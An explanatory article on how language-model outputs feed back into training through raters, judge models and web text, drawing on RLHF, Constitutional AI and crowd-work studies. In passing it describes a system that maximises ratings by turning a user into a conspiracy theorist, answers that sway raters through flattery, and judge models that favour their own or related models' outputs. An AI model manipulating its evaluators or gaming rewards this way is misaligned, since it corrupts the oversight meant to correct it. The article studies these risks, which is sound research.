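# Feedback loops between trained language models and the raters and text they learn from

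## How a model's outputs return to its training, and why that matters for its values

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train the language models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in two broad stages, first on enormous quantities of text and then on people's judgments of their answers. Both stages shape how an assistant responds when a user asks what is fair, kind or permissible. In the early years of these systems, people wrote nearly all of the text and made nearly all of the judgments, so influence ran from people to models. Influence now runs in both directions, because models write some of the text, and the people who judge answers have read the output of earlier models and sometimes consulted them. This raises the question of whether values learned in such a loop still depend on anything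 outside it.

### From public text to approved answers

The first stage is pretraining. Developers have the model predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in existing text, then adjust its internal parameters to make the actual token more probable. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model's training text at more than ten trillion tokens and lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, among the sources.

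Much of a model's ability to handle moral questions comes from the text it was trained on. Suppose a user has promised to help her brother move house on Saturday, but a friend offers her a concert ticket for the same day, and she asks whether she may cancel. Advice columns, novels and forum quarrels are full of similar cases, and a model that has learned to continue such writing has learned a good deal about what people think of broken promises.

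A pretrained model tends to continue the text of a question instead of answering it. Lambert's (2025) textbook on the second stage of training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large Meta model prompted with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Developers therefore fine-tune the model on examples of questions with good answers. They then train it to give answers that people approve of, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

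1. The model writes two answers to the same question. In answer A it advises the user to keep her promise unless her brother releases her from it. In answer B it advises her to go to the concert, since he can find other help.
2. A rater picks the better answer. A rater is a person, or a model in a person's place, who judges answers so that developers can use the judgments in training. The records of these choices are preference data.
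3. Developers fit a reward model to the preference data. This is usually a copy of the language model with its final part altered, so that it gives any answer a single number, a prediction of how much raters would approve.
4. Developers train the language model against the reward model. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

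The dispositions to judge and act that a model acquires in this way are its approval-trained values.

Step 3 usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B - r_A))

If the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, then r_B - r_A is -1, exp(-1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that about 73 in 100 raters will choose the advice to keep the promise.

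Training fits the reward model by working backwards from raters' choices to scores. For each recorded choice, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose, and training lowers the average penalty. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 when a rater picks A and 1.31 when a rater picks B. The best-fitting gap between the scores is 1 if 73 percent of raters choose A, and it rises to 2 if opinion shifts and 88 percent choose A.

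A reward model's scores also have no zero point. Adding ten to both answers' scores doesn't change the prediction of which one raters will prefer, so no score marks where advice becomes right. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a reward model as a proxy that is built from comparisons and underdetermined by the data wherever raters have made none. Lambert also points out that raters only have to prefer the chosen answer to the one beside it, and both may be wrong.

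For arithmetic or computer code, developers can avoid relying on raters' approval by having a program check the answer, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. No such program exists for questions like whether the sister may go to the concert, so training on them after pretraining depends mostly on approval.

### Where an earlier model can enter

If raters and writers had no contact with models, all this would be a one-way process. There are five points at which an earlier model can get in:

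1. A model writes the answers that raters compare. If neither draft includes the idea of asking the brother to release his sister from her promise, no rater can approve of it.
2. A model helps the rater. Unsure about the promise, the rater pastes both answers into a chatbot and goes along with its choice.
3. A model changes the rater's opinions. After a year of asking a chatbot about family quarrels, the rater has come to think that small promises are negotiable, and picks B without consulting anything.
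4. A model replaces the rater. A second model receives both answers, along with a written principle about considerate behaviour, and outputs "A".
5. A model writes text used in pretraining. Somebody posts a chatbot's essay on when to break promises, and a web crawler collects it for the next model.

Developers deliberately collect preference data on answers from the model they are training, or from a closely related one, because models write differently and a reward model is most reliable on the kind of answer it was trained on. They also collect this data in rounds. Lambert cites fourteen stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2. From the second round on, raters choose among answers that earlier raters' preferences have already shaped.

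Developers also commonly replace human raters with models. The earliest documented large-scale case is Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic uses for its Claude models. People write a list of principles, and a model compares pairs of answers using a principle from the list. People keep some outside control by choosing the principles, but a model decides how they apply to each pair. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are high in noise and low in bias, and that model-made preference data are the reverse. This difference matters in a feedback loop because averaging partly cancels the errors of many different people, while a bias in a single judging model affects every label it produces. The balance between human and model-made judgments in the latest systems is not public.

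The companies have disclosed more about pretraining text. OpenAI crawled web pages for GPT-6 Astra up to May 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, so the crawl presumably included many pages that people wrote with a model's help. OpenAI also trained Astra on synthetic data, which GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated for the purpose. It had already trained GPT-5.5 partly on GPT-5.4's output, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026). A quirk of GPT-5.4 could therefore reach Astra both directly and through GPT-5.5.

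Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists several sources through which model outputs can return to training: web pages collected up to July 2026, preference data for reinforcement learning, and synthetic data from the company's own unreleased models. Chats can also be included if users have pressed a feedback button or otherwise given permission. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says what share of its training text models wrote, or how much of that share concerns moral questions. OpenAI's examples of what its specialized generating models are for include coding, reasoning and safety. Nobody outside the companies can tell from these documents how much of a model's view of promises comes from earlier model outputs.

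### The form of a debunking argument

Learning that a value came out of such a circle may or may not be a reason to distrust it. Philosophers discuss the general problem under the name of debunking arguments, which attack the justification of a belief by way of its cause. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, reduces them to two premises and a conclusion:

- Causal premise: X explains why S believes that p.
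- Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process, meaning one that does not track the truth.
- Conclusion: S is not justified in believing that p.

A belief tracks something if the belief would have been different had that thing been different. Someone who chooses beliefs by flipping a coin fails this test, because the coin would have landed the same way whatever the facts were. Kahane's doting mother also fails it, because she would have admired her son's actions just as much if he had done the opposite.

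Korman, in *Debunking arguments*, finds the same step in debates about colour, mathematics, religion and much else. Each argument moves from an explanation of a mental state to a negative assessment of it. The best-known versions in ethics, by Sharon Street and Richard Joyce, cite evolution as the cause.

Kahane notes that such an argument leaves open whether p is true. Someone who forms a belief by flipping a coin may still be right, and debunking a belief in p gives no support to its opposite. The causal premise is also harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some irrelevant causes in its history. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that doesn't count against relativity. The argument undermines a belief only if the off-track cause explains it so fully that it leaves no room for a truth-tracking process.

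The argument needs one adjustment to apply to language models. Whether a model believes anything is contested, but the argument can target the belief the sister forms when she takes the model's advice. Raters' approval explains why the model told her to keep the promise, and hence why she thinks she ought to. If raters would have approved of that advice regardless of what she ought to do, her belief loses its support unless she has reasons of her own. RLHF strongly supports the causal premise because it makes a model's answers depend on approval, though pretraining text also shapes those answers. Most of the dispute is over the epistemic premise.

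### A standard that moves

Even without a feedback loop, raters' approval can be a poor guide. A company might hire raters who all take promises lightly, and its model would learn to give advice that does the same. But other people's views would stay the same, so they could compare the model's advice with those views, notice the difference, and hire different raters. A loop is worse in one respect, because the model's outputs can shift the views people use to judge it toward those outputs, which makes the error harder to notice.

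An example with invented numbers shows how a model's influence on its raters can change where training ends. On a scale of strictness about promises from 0 to 100, raters start at 60 and a freshly pretrained model starts at 90. In each round of training, the model moves half of the way toward the raters. If the raters don't change, the model ends at 60. If the raters also talk to the model and move a tenth of the way toward it in each round, they are at 63 after one round and the model is at 75. After two rounds, the raters are at 64.2 and the model is at 69, and both eventually settle at 65.

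In either case the disagreement disappears, so a developer who checks only whether raters approve of the model's advice will record the same success. But when raters' views can change, the result depends on where the model started. If it had started at 30, everyone would have ended at 55. This dependence on an accidental starting point is called path dependence, and it does not occur when raters' views are fixed. Biologists study a similar feedback loop in organisms that change the environment that selects them.

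Standard reinforcement learning doesn't account for this feedback, because it treats the reward as a fixed function. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a formal framework in which a system's actions can change the person who evaluates them. In one of their examples, a system can either show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first exposure at -100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step does best by converting him, as long as the run lasts more than two steps.

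They see a related weakness in ordinary RLHF. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so flattery, an authoritative tone or an omitted difficulty can sway their judgment in the answer's favour before they rate it. Collecting fresh ratings may not fix this, because a person whose opinion the system has changed will sincerely report the changed opinion.

A model can also change its raters for the better. People pay tutors to change them, and Carroll and colleagues mention teaching assistants and therapy chatbots as systems whose whole value lies in influence. A rater who has discussed a dozen cases with a good model may judge the next one better than before. Raters also learn from their own lives, for example by seeing what happens when they let a brother down. The least realistic feature of the calculation above is that no such experience pulls the raters back toward 60.

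### What approval might track

To call raters' approval "off track", we have to say what it should be tracking. Kahane argues that debunking arguments in ethics tacitly assume objectivism, the view that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes. Philosophers who reject objectivism can't fault approval for missing such truths. They can still object to a feedback loop, though, because approval may be meant to reflect people's attitudes, which a bad training process can misrepresent. Approval might track any of three things, and a loop that is acceptable by one of these standards can fail by another.

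Moral facts are the hardest target for raters' approval to track. If it is simply true that a promise binds the sister until her brother releases her, approval tracks this fact only if raters would have favoured different advice had promises not bound people in that way. No instrument measures such facts, so we can be confident that raters track them only if we are confident in something the raters do, such as weighing reasons or noticing who gets hurt.

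People's considered attitudes are what they would think about promises if they had accurate information and time to reflect. This target needs no facts beyond human minds, and it leaves room for people to improve. But somebody has to decide what counts as accurate and how much reflection is enough. Carroll and colleagues discuss training on one such "privileged" version of a person and object that picking it already involves a moral choice. People may also use a chatbot to reflect, in which case the feedback loop affects the reflection that was supposed to check it.

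The attitudes people held before the model influenced them seem safest from the feedback loop, since no later model can alter them. In principle, developers can also record them in advance as reference data, meaning training data that the model in the loop has not influenced. But these attitudes don't reflect later changes in people's views. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences, which endorsed unhealthy habits of thought. It would keep encouraging those habits after he had begun to question them. Carroll and colleagues also consider asking what people would have come to think if the system had never existed. That allows for change, but it excludes any improvement the system might have brought, and nobody can observe it directly. Each of the eight objectives they compared either left the system with a reason to influence people in ways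 they might not want or made it so cautious that it would often do nothing.

The raters' drift from 60 to 65 is a five-point error if the target is their earlier attitudes. If the target is the moral facts, the drift could be an improvement, provided that promises bind more strictly than the raters used to think. Whether it fits their considered attitudes depends on how it came about. The raters may have learned from the model's answers that a brother who counts on his sister will turn down other offers of help, which is a reason they could accept on reflection. Or they may have read the same advice so often that it began to sound obvious. The preference data would look the same in both cases, because it records which answer the raters preferred but not why.

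## Raters who consult chatbots, and chatbots used as raters

Preference data don't record who or what made each choice. A careful rater, a rater who copies a chatbot's pick, and a model used as a rater all produce the same record, but only the careful rater's choice is independent of an earlier model's values.

### How many workers use a model

The best evidence on copying comes from crowd work, in which people do short tasks for small payments on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. In June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar apiece to condense abstracts from a medical journal to about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They recorded every keystroke, including copying and pasting, and analysed 46 summaries, nearly all by different workers.

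To recognize machine-written summaries, the researchers trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed, and 320 that ChatGPT produced from the same instructions. The classifier was right 99 percent of the time on test examples. It marked 21 of the 46 new summaries (46 percent) as machine-written at a probability cutoff of 50 percent, and 15 (33 percent) at a cutoff of 98 percent. As a check, the researchers used keystroke data to identify five workers who had pasted nothing, and the classifier had marked all five of their summaries as human. Most of the summaries it marked as machine-written shared little text with the original abstract, so whatever those workers had pasted probably came from somewhere else.

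The estimate of 33 to 46 percent is based on very few summaries, and the confidence intervals for its lower and upper figures together span 20 to 61 percent. The researchers also chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for ChatGPT.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up on Prolific a month later, still put the figure at about a third. The study, of 720 workers, also tested whether different requests not to use a model, and obstacles to copying the text, would reduce the practice. Estimated use was 27.6 percent among workers who received no request and faced no obstacle, and 15.9 percent among those who received a direct request and saw the abstract only as an image. Of 31 workers whom the strictest tests caught, 11 admitted using a model. The machine-written summaries were much more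 alike than the human ones but kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords (40 percent against 31), so a requester who looked only at quality would have had reason to prefer them.

By 2025 the rate of chatbot use among crowd workers depended heavily on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using a model, who pasted something into every open question, or who both copied survey text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere. They flagged 4 of 50 participants on Prolific and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Two in five of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of that figure may reflect organized fraud more than the habits of ordinary workers. The researchers found no AI use in a separate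 Prolific group that they had asked to avoid it.

Flagged participants also differed from the rest on six of the nine multiple-choice questions about opinions. For instance, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private places such as bedrooms. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether a chatbot had supplied these answers or careless people had clicked at random, because a multiple-choice answer gives little evidence of how it was chosen.

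Researchers who buy this kind of data often do not know whether a model helped produce it. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of these, 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 of the 100 had noticed model use in their data. The most experienced were more likely to have noticed it. Six of the 44 had kept the suspect answers without marking them. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

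None of these studies measured how often people use chatbots when they compare two answers and pick one, which is how preference data are collected. The rate could be lower, since picking an answer takes less effort than writing a paragraph, or higher, since pasting two long answers into a chatbot is quicker than reading them.

Even a moderate rate of copying from chatbots would affect the reward model. Suppose that 60 of every 100 unaided raters prefer the advice to keep the promise over the advice to go to the concert. If 30 of the 100 instead copy a chatbot that always picks the promise, 42 of the other 70 still choose it, for a total of 72 votes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores rises from 0.41 to 0.94. If the chatbot always picks the concert, the promise gets only the 42 votes, and the reward model learns to score the concert higher. The vote would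 be tied if just one rater in six copied that chatbot.

### Contractors who train commercial models

The companies that build chat assistants mostly rely on contractors as raters, whom they can screen and dismiss. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media published *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), based on leaked documents and interviews. It reported that hundreds of contractors for OpenAI read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and criticize the replies. Part of their job is to make the model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users and agree with them. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

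A week later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that some of OpenAI's contractors had lost their jobs for having AI do the work. Cox also describes an internal document that bars people who review other contractors' work from using AI to review or to write comments. The ban includes the writing aid Grammarly and machine translation. Reviewers may not use AI detectors either, because the detectors are unreliable. They must instead judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work, and they must not tell contractors what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

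Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, a company that hires contractors for AI developers. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests in tools to detect misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. One contractor who had shared an apparent termination letter said they had "needed a little boost".

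This reporting shows that the practice exists, but not how common it is. One contractor said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, but this is the impression of someone who saw only part of the workforce. The number of dismissals leaves out anyone the reviewers missed, and nobody knows how many people that is. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast work. When a contractor only picks A or B and writes nothing, speed is the only one of these signs that could reveal chatbot use.

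A contractor who avoids AI may still judge carelessly. Another of Cox's sources, who had trained models for several companies, said they either chose answers at random or deliberately chose the worst one.

### What a suggestion does to a judgment

Many raters who see a model's opinion will still read the answers and think about them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much a model's suggestions influence people who are free to reject them, using more than 7,000 annotations from 410 annotators.

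The annotators read excerpts from recorded conversations in which New Yorkers talked about COVID-19 and their decisions about vaccination. For each excerpt they chose which of 20 themes were present, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a theme counted as present if at least three of the five chose it. A control group worked alone. The other annotators saw GPT-4's suggested themes in one of three forms:

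- a list under the excerpt, headed "Suggested tags";
- the same list with a heading that identified the tags as coming from AI;
- labels already highlighted in the form that the annotators had to fill in.

The researchers then counted how many of GPT-4's suggested labels the human group had also applied.

| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
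| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The effect appeared even when people knew the tags came from AI, since all three forms fell within these ranges. Highlighting produced the most unanimity, at 38 percent. The assisted annotators were no faster than the control group and failed simple comprehension questions no more often, so laziness is not an obvious explanation. They also reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the community. The main effect recurred, though more weakly, when the suggestions came from Meta's Llama model.

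The suggestions also changed which themes seemed common. Unaided annotators labeled 4 of the 200 excerpts as describing a vaccination decision based on data, which made this the rarest of the personal motives. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list gave 19 excerpts that label, which tied it for second place. An analyst working from the assisted labels would have reached different conclusions about why New Yorkers got vaccinated, even though people had checked every label.

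Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against each set of human labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that appear in the human set with the share of the human labels that the model found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided group and 0.79 against the group that had seen its suggestions. For one theme, about trust and rapport with community organizations, the score went from 0.28 to 0.82. GPT-4's labels were identical in both tests, so the scores differed only because the human labels did, as in the earlier calculation in which raters drift toward the model they are judging.

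The higher score does not prove that the assisted labels were worse. The annotators were crowd workers using a complicated list of themes, and they agreed only moderately without help. GPT-4's suggestions may have helped them notice things they had missed. Schroeder and colleagues point out that anyone who uses such labels must show that the model's reading is better than people's, which is hard to do when a task has several defensible answers. Agreement among annotators is the usual evidence of reliability, but here it rose because everyone had seen the same suggestion, so their judgments were not fully independent.

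The annotators also labeled only what a speaker was talking about, and did not judge whether an answer was good, let alone whether a promise is binding. Someone with firm views about family obligations might resist a chatbot's verdict more than a crowd worker resists a tag about community organizations.

Raters' views may not be so firm. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many raters have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot, especially on questions of value. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from preference datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped raters' recorded choices between texts, and 91 percent of the swaps went unnoticed. People who don't notice that their choice has changed probably didn't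 hold it very strongly. A chatbot's suggestion would easily sway such raters, though it would more often replace a choice that depended on mood or wording than a considered judgment.

### Detecting copied choices without an answer key

Developers can't rely on the standard measure of a reward model, its accuracy on pairs of answers, to reveal contaminated preference data. Wu corrupted growing shares of the labels used to train reward models. Halving the reward signal took corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels, and even then the accuracy hardly changed.

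Detectors of machine-written text are useless here too, since a rater's whole output may be one letter. A developer also can't grade raters against the right answers if it hired them to find out what people prefer. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts peer prediction, which scores each rater by how informative their answers are about other raters' answers. Ordinary peer prediction fails when two raters consult similar chatbots, because their copied answers agree very well. In the paper's method, the developer first puts the same questions to a model, then looks for agreement between raters that the model's answers can't explain.

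The method sorts the questions by the model's answer and scores each rater within each group:

score = P(rater and peer agree on the same question) − P(rater's answer to one question matches the peer's answer to another)

Suppose that, among comparisons in which the model chose the first answer, careful raters choose the first answer 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, and always agree with one another. Two careful raters then match every time on the same question and 58 percent of the time on different questions (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so each scores 0.42 (1 − 0.58). A rater who copies the model always chooses the first answer, which matches a careful rater 70 percent of the time on both the same question and different ones, so the copier scores zero (0.7 − 0.7).

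Zhang and colleagues tested this on 10,461 comparisons between model-written answers, the kind of data used to train reward models. They replaced some of the human raters with simulated cheaters, including some who submitted GPT-4's choices. The method scored a real rater above a simulated cheater about 85 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the best older method. This is accurate enough to select raters whose work should be reviewed, but not to justify dismissing them.

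The method works best when the cheaters use the developer's model. It also assumes that a rater either does the work or copies. A rater who forms an opinion and then lets a chatbot adjust it, as the annotators in Schroeder's experiment seem to have done, can escape detection. And because the score counts only what a rater adds to the model's answers, an honest rater who agrees with the model about everything also gets zero. The test would become less useful as people and models came to agree more, whether the people or the models had changed. In one of the datasets, GPT-4's choices predicted a human rater's choices better than a human expert's did, before the researchers corrected for a second set of GPT-4 answers.

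### Models in the rater's place

A developer who worries about raters secretly using a model can openly use a model as the rater instead. The developer then knows which model did the judging and what instructions it had. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) described in *Constitutional AI* how Anthropic did this for judgments about harm. They started with a model that had been trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it would help with almost anything.

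1. The researchers gave the model requests designed to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi network. They then told it to criticize its own answer by a written principle and to rewrite it.
2. They trained the model further on the rewritten answers, which made it refuse and explain why.
3. They had this new model write two answers to each of many harmful requests. A model then received the request, both answers and a principle, in the form of a multiple-choice question about which answer was better.
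4. They combined the resulting choices with human raters' judgments of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used it for reinforcement learning in the usual way.

People therefore labeled answers for helpfulness but not for harm. Crowd workers who compared the finished models found the one trained on AI feedback less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human feedback alone. In a separate test on 438 pairs of answers, large models that reasoned step by step were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. A model can evidently learn enough about people's views of harm from text and earlier training to stand in for raters in many cases.

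That success is weaker evidence about a loop than about a single round. Bai and colleagues wrote that the reward model distils a language model's *interpretations* of the principles. Suppose a user asks whether to keep a promise to help their brother or go to a concert with a friend who has already paid for the ticket, and the judge is instructed to prefer the answer that shows more consideration for others. The judge favours keeping the promise if it gives most weight to the brother, but it could favour the concert if it gives more weight to the friend. The judge's earlier training determines that weighting, because the principle doesn't. If a developer uses the newly trained model as the next judge, its way of settling such cases carries over.

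### Judges that favour related models

The feedback loop becomes stronger if a model used as a rater prefers answers because they resemble its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. Each model chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, without being told who had written which. All three favoured their own summaries, most strongly over those written by people.

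The models could also recognize their own summaries to some degree, GPT-4 with 73.5 percent accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries better, the models' preference for those summaries grew roughly in proportion. In another test, the researchers put false labels on the summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to favouring whichever summary was labelled as their own on one of the two sets of articles, but showed no clear switch on the other. These results suggest that recognition causes some of the preference, though Panickssery and colleagues did not claim to have proved it.

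A judge that ranks its own answers first may do so because they are better. Several recent studies try to separate favouritism from quality, and they disagree about how much favouritism is left after accounting for quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (early 2026) accounts for the possibility that a judge chooses its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. It compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a similar wrong answer from a model of about the same ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

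Raw scores can mislead about whether a model favors its own outputs. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports scores from ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In the raw scores, three judges rated their own outputs clearly higher than other models' and two rated their own clearly lower. GPT-5.5 gave its own outputs an average of 5.78 and others' 4.92, while Grok 4.3 gave its own 3.68 and others' 4.35. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

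*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) finds the opposite on medical questions, by comparing the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outsiders did, including judges whose answers rarely came first. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the effect. Hiding names is not much of a safeguard, because the judges favoured their own answers without being told who had written them, and telling them reduced the effect only slightly. They were about as generous to answers from other models in the same developer's line.

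The fixed-answer comparison rules out the explanation that some answers are simply better, but it leaves another open. A model's standards for a good medical answer shape both what it writes and what it rates highly, and those standards may sometimes be right where the outside judges are wrong. Whether to call this self-preference matters more for ranking products than for understanding a feedback loop, because a judge that shares the standards of the model in training will favor what that model already tends to do, whether or not the judge recognizes its own work. As a small example of shared standards, GPT-4's and Llama's theme labels for the New York conversations matched each other with an F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.47 and 0.44 against unaided people's labels.

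Correcting for quality also requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which studies preference within model families, cites work that uses tasks with checkable answers for this purpose. A checkable answer can show that a judge has favoured a related model's arithmetic mistake. With moral advice, a judge's leniency toward related models could be bias or insight, and the only evidence against it would be another judge's opinion.

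A judge model can also be related to the model it rates through training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studied "student" models trained on text that another model generated, and found that judges favoured students that had learned from a related model. That model could be the judge itself, a model with an inheritance relationship to it, or another member of its family. This bias was harder to detect than previously known ones. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text from three earlier GPT models, so Astra would count as a related student if any of the three served as its judge. OpenAI has not made public which models do such judging.

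A developer can reduce these biases by using judges from several companies and by checking a sample of their choices against people's. But models from different companies have learned from much of the same public text, so they may share opinions about promises. The comparison with people is also a less independent check if those people consult chatbots.

### Written principles as an outside input

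A defender of AI feedback can reply that the judge's instructions come from outside the loop, since people wrote the principles and the text doesn't change when the raters' opinions or the model's habits drift. Bai and colleagues add that anyone can read a short list and object to it, whereas nobody can grasp the combined effect of tens of thousands of individual preferences. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 replaces the standalone principles with explanations of why the model should act in certain ways. These explanations should leave fewer plausible readings than bare instructions do, because a judge can check which reading serves the stated purpose.

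The tracking test supports this reply. If Anthropic's staff had written a principle that put spontaneity above reliability, the judge would presumably have preferred the concert, and the trained model would have advised accordingly. The model's values therefore depend on a document that the model did not write.

A developer could measure how much a model's behaviour depends on a written principle, and how much on the chatbot that applies it as a judge, by changing the principle while keeping the same judge and then changing the judge while keeping the same principle. If the model's advice about promises, for example, shifts mainly when the wording changes, the principle has more influence than the judge. If the advice shifts mainly when a different judge reads the same words, the principle provides less outside input than it seems to. The result will probably vary by subject, because a rule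 against helping people break into wifi networks leaves little to interpret, while a principle about considerate behaviour leaves a great deal.

The people who write the principles are also partly inside the loop. Bai and colleagues used only about ten principles, which they said they had chosen in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way for research purposes. Iterating presumably meant rewording the principles after seeing how the model responded to them. That is a sensible way to write instructions, but it lets the model's behaviour influence the text that is supposed to correct it. Bai and colleagues recommended that a larger group of stakeholders redevelop the principles, which would help if the group brought opinions that the model had not already shaped.

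A model acting as judge can also misread a principle without anyone noticing. To catch the error, someone has to compare the judge's choices with what people take the principle to mean, and a second model used for this comparison could misread the principle too. Bai and colleagues had crowd workers assess the finished models. They published in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so those workers are very unlikely to have consulted it. A developer who repeats the assessment now has to find raters who will read the answers themselves, and many of those raters will have been talking to chatbots for years.

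## Moral judgments that shift after talking with a model

A chatbot may have shaped some of a rater's opinions even if the rater reads both answers and consults nothing while rating. That influence would matter most to a feedback loop if it lasted until the person next rated an answer and shifted many people's opinions in the same direction.

### From people to an AI and back to people

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, came closest to testing the whole feedback loop. In experiments with a total of 1,401 participants, they measured a slight bias in people, trained an AI on those people's judgments, and had new people work with the AI.

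In the main task, fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The task had a right answer because the researchers had made the faces by blending a sad expression with a happy one in known proportions. Exactly half of the sets were more sad than happy, but participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time.

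The researchers then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, again half of them sad. It classified 65 percent of them as "more sad". The same program was 96 percent accurate and almost unbiased when trained on the correct answers, so the extra bias came from training it to predict people's answers.

People's answers were noisy, matching the truth only 63 percent of the time, and a program predicting noisy answers matches more of them if it favors the more common answer. In an extreme case, 53 percent of the labels are "sad" but nothing in the pictures indicates which ones. A program that always answers "sad" matches 53 percent of these labels, while one that answers "sad" at random 53 percent of the time matches only 50.2 percent (0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47). When Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on labels like these, it called every set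 sad. When they instead trained it on correct labels, with just enough switched to add the same three-point bias, its bias stayed at three points.

RLHF can turn a small majority among raters into a nearly uniform answer from the model. If 53 of 100 raters prefer the advice to keep a promise, that advice gets a slightly higher score, and a language model trained hard enough toward higher scores will give it nearly every time. Developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which limits the effect.

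In the last step, 50 new people first judged 150 sets of faces alone and answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. For the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's, and could then change their own. They switched in 33 percent of the cases where the classifier's answer differed from theirs. They also learned the classifier's bias. The share of "more sad" among their first answers, which they gave before seeing the classifier's answer for the same set, rose from 51 percent in the first of six blocks to 61 percent in the last.

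A parallel chain used people in place of the classifier. Fifty participants studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets. They called 55 percent of them sad, not significantly different from the first group's 53 percent. Another 50 people then saw this second group's answers. They switched their own answers in only 11 percent of disagreements, and the share of sets they initially called sad stayed at about 51 percent.

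To test whether the classifier had more influence because its bias was stronger or because people trusted an AI more, the researchers also swapped the labels. People who saw the classifier's answers but thought they were another person's reached 55 percent by the last block. People who saw human answers but thought they were an AI's reached almost the same figure. Both the stronger bias and the belief that an AI was answering therefore contributed.

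In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, answering before they saw an algorithm's estimate. When the algorithm was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. When it overestimated by about 25 points, their estimates rose by about two points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two effects were equally large relative to their starting points. The researchers could tell improvement from distortion only because they knew the correct percentages.

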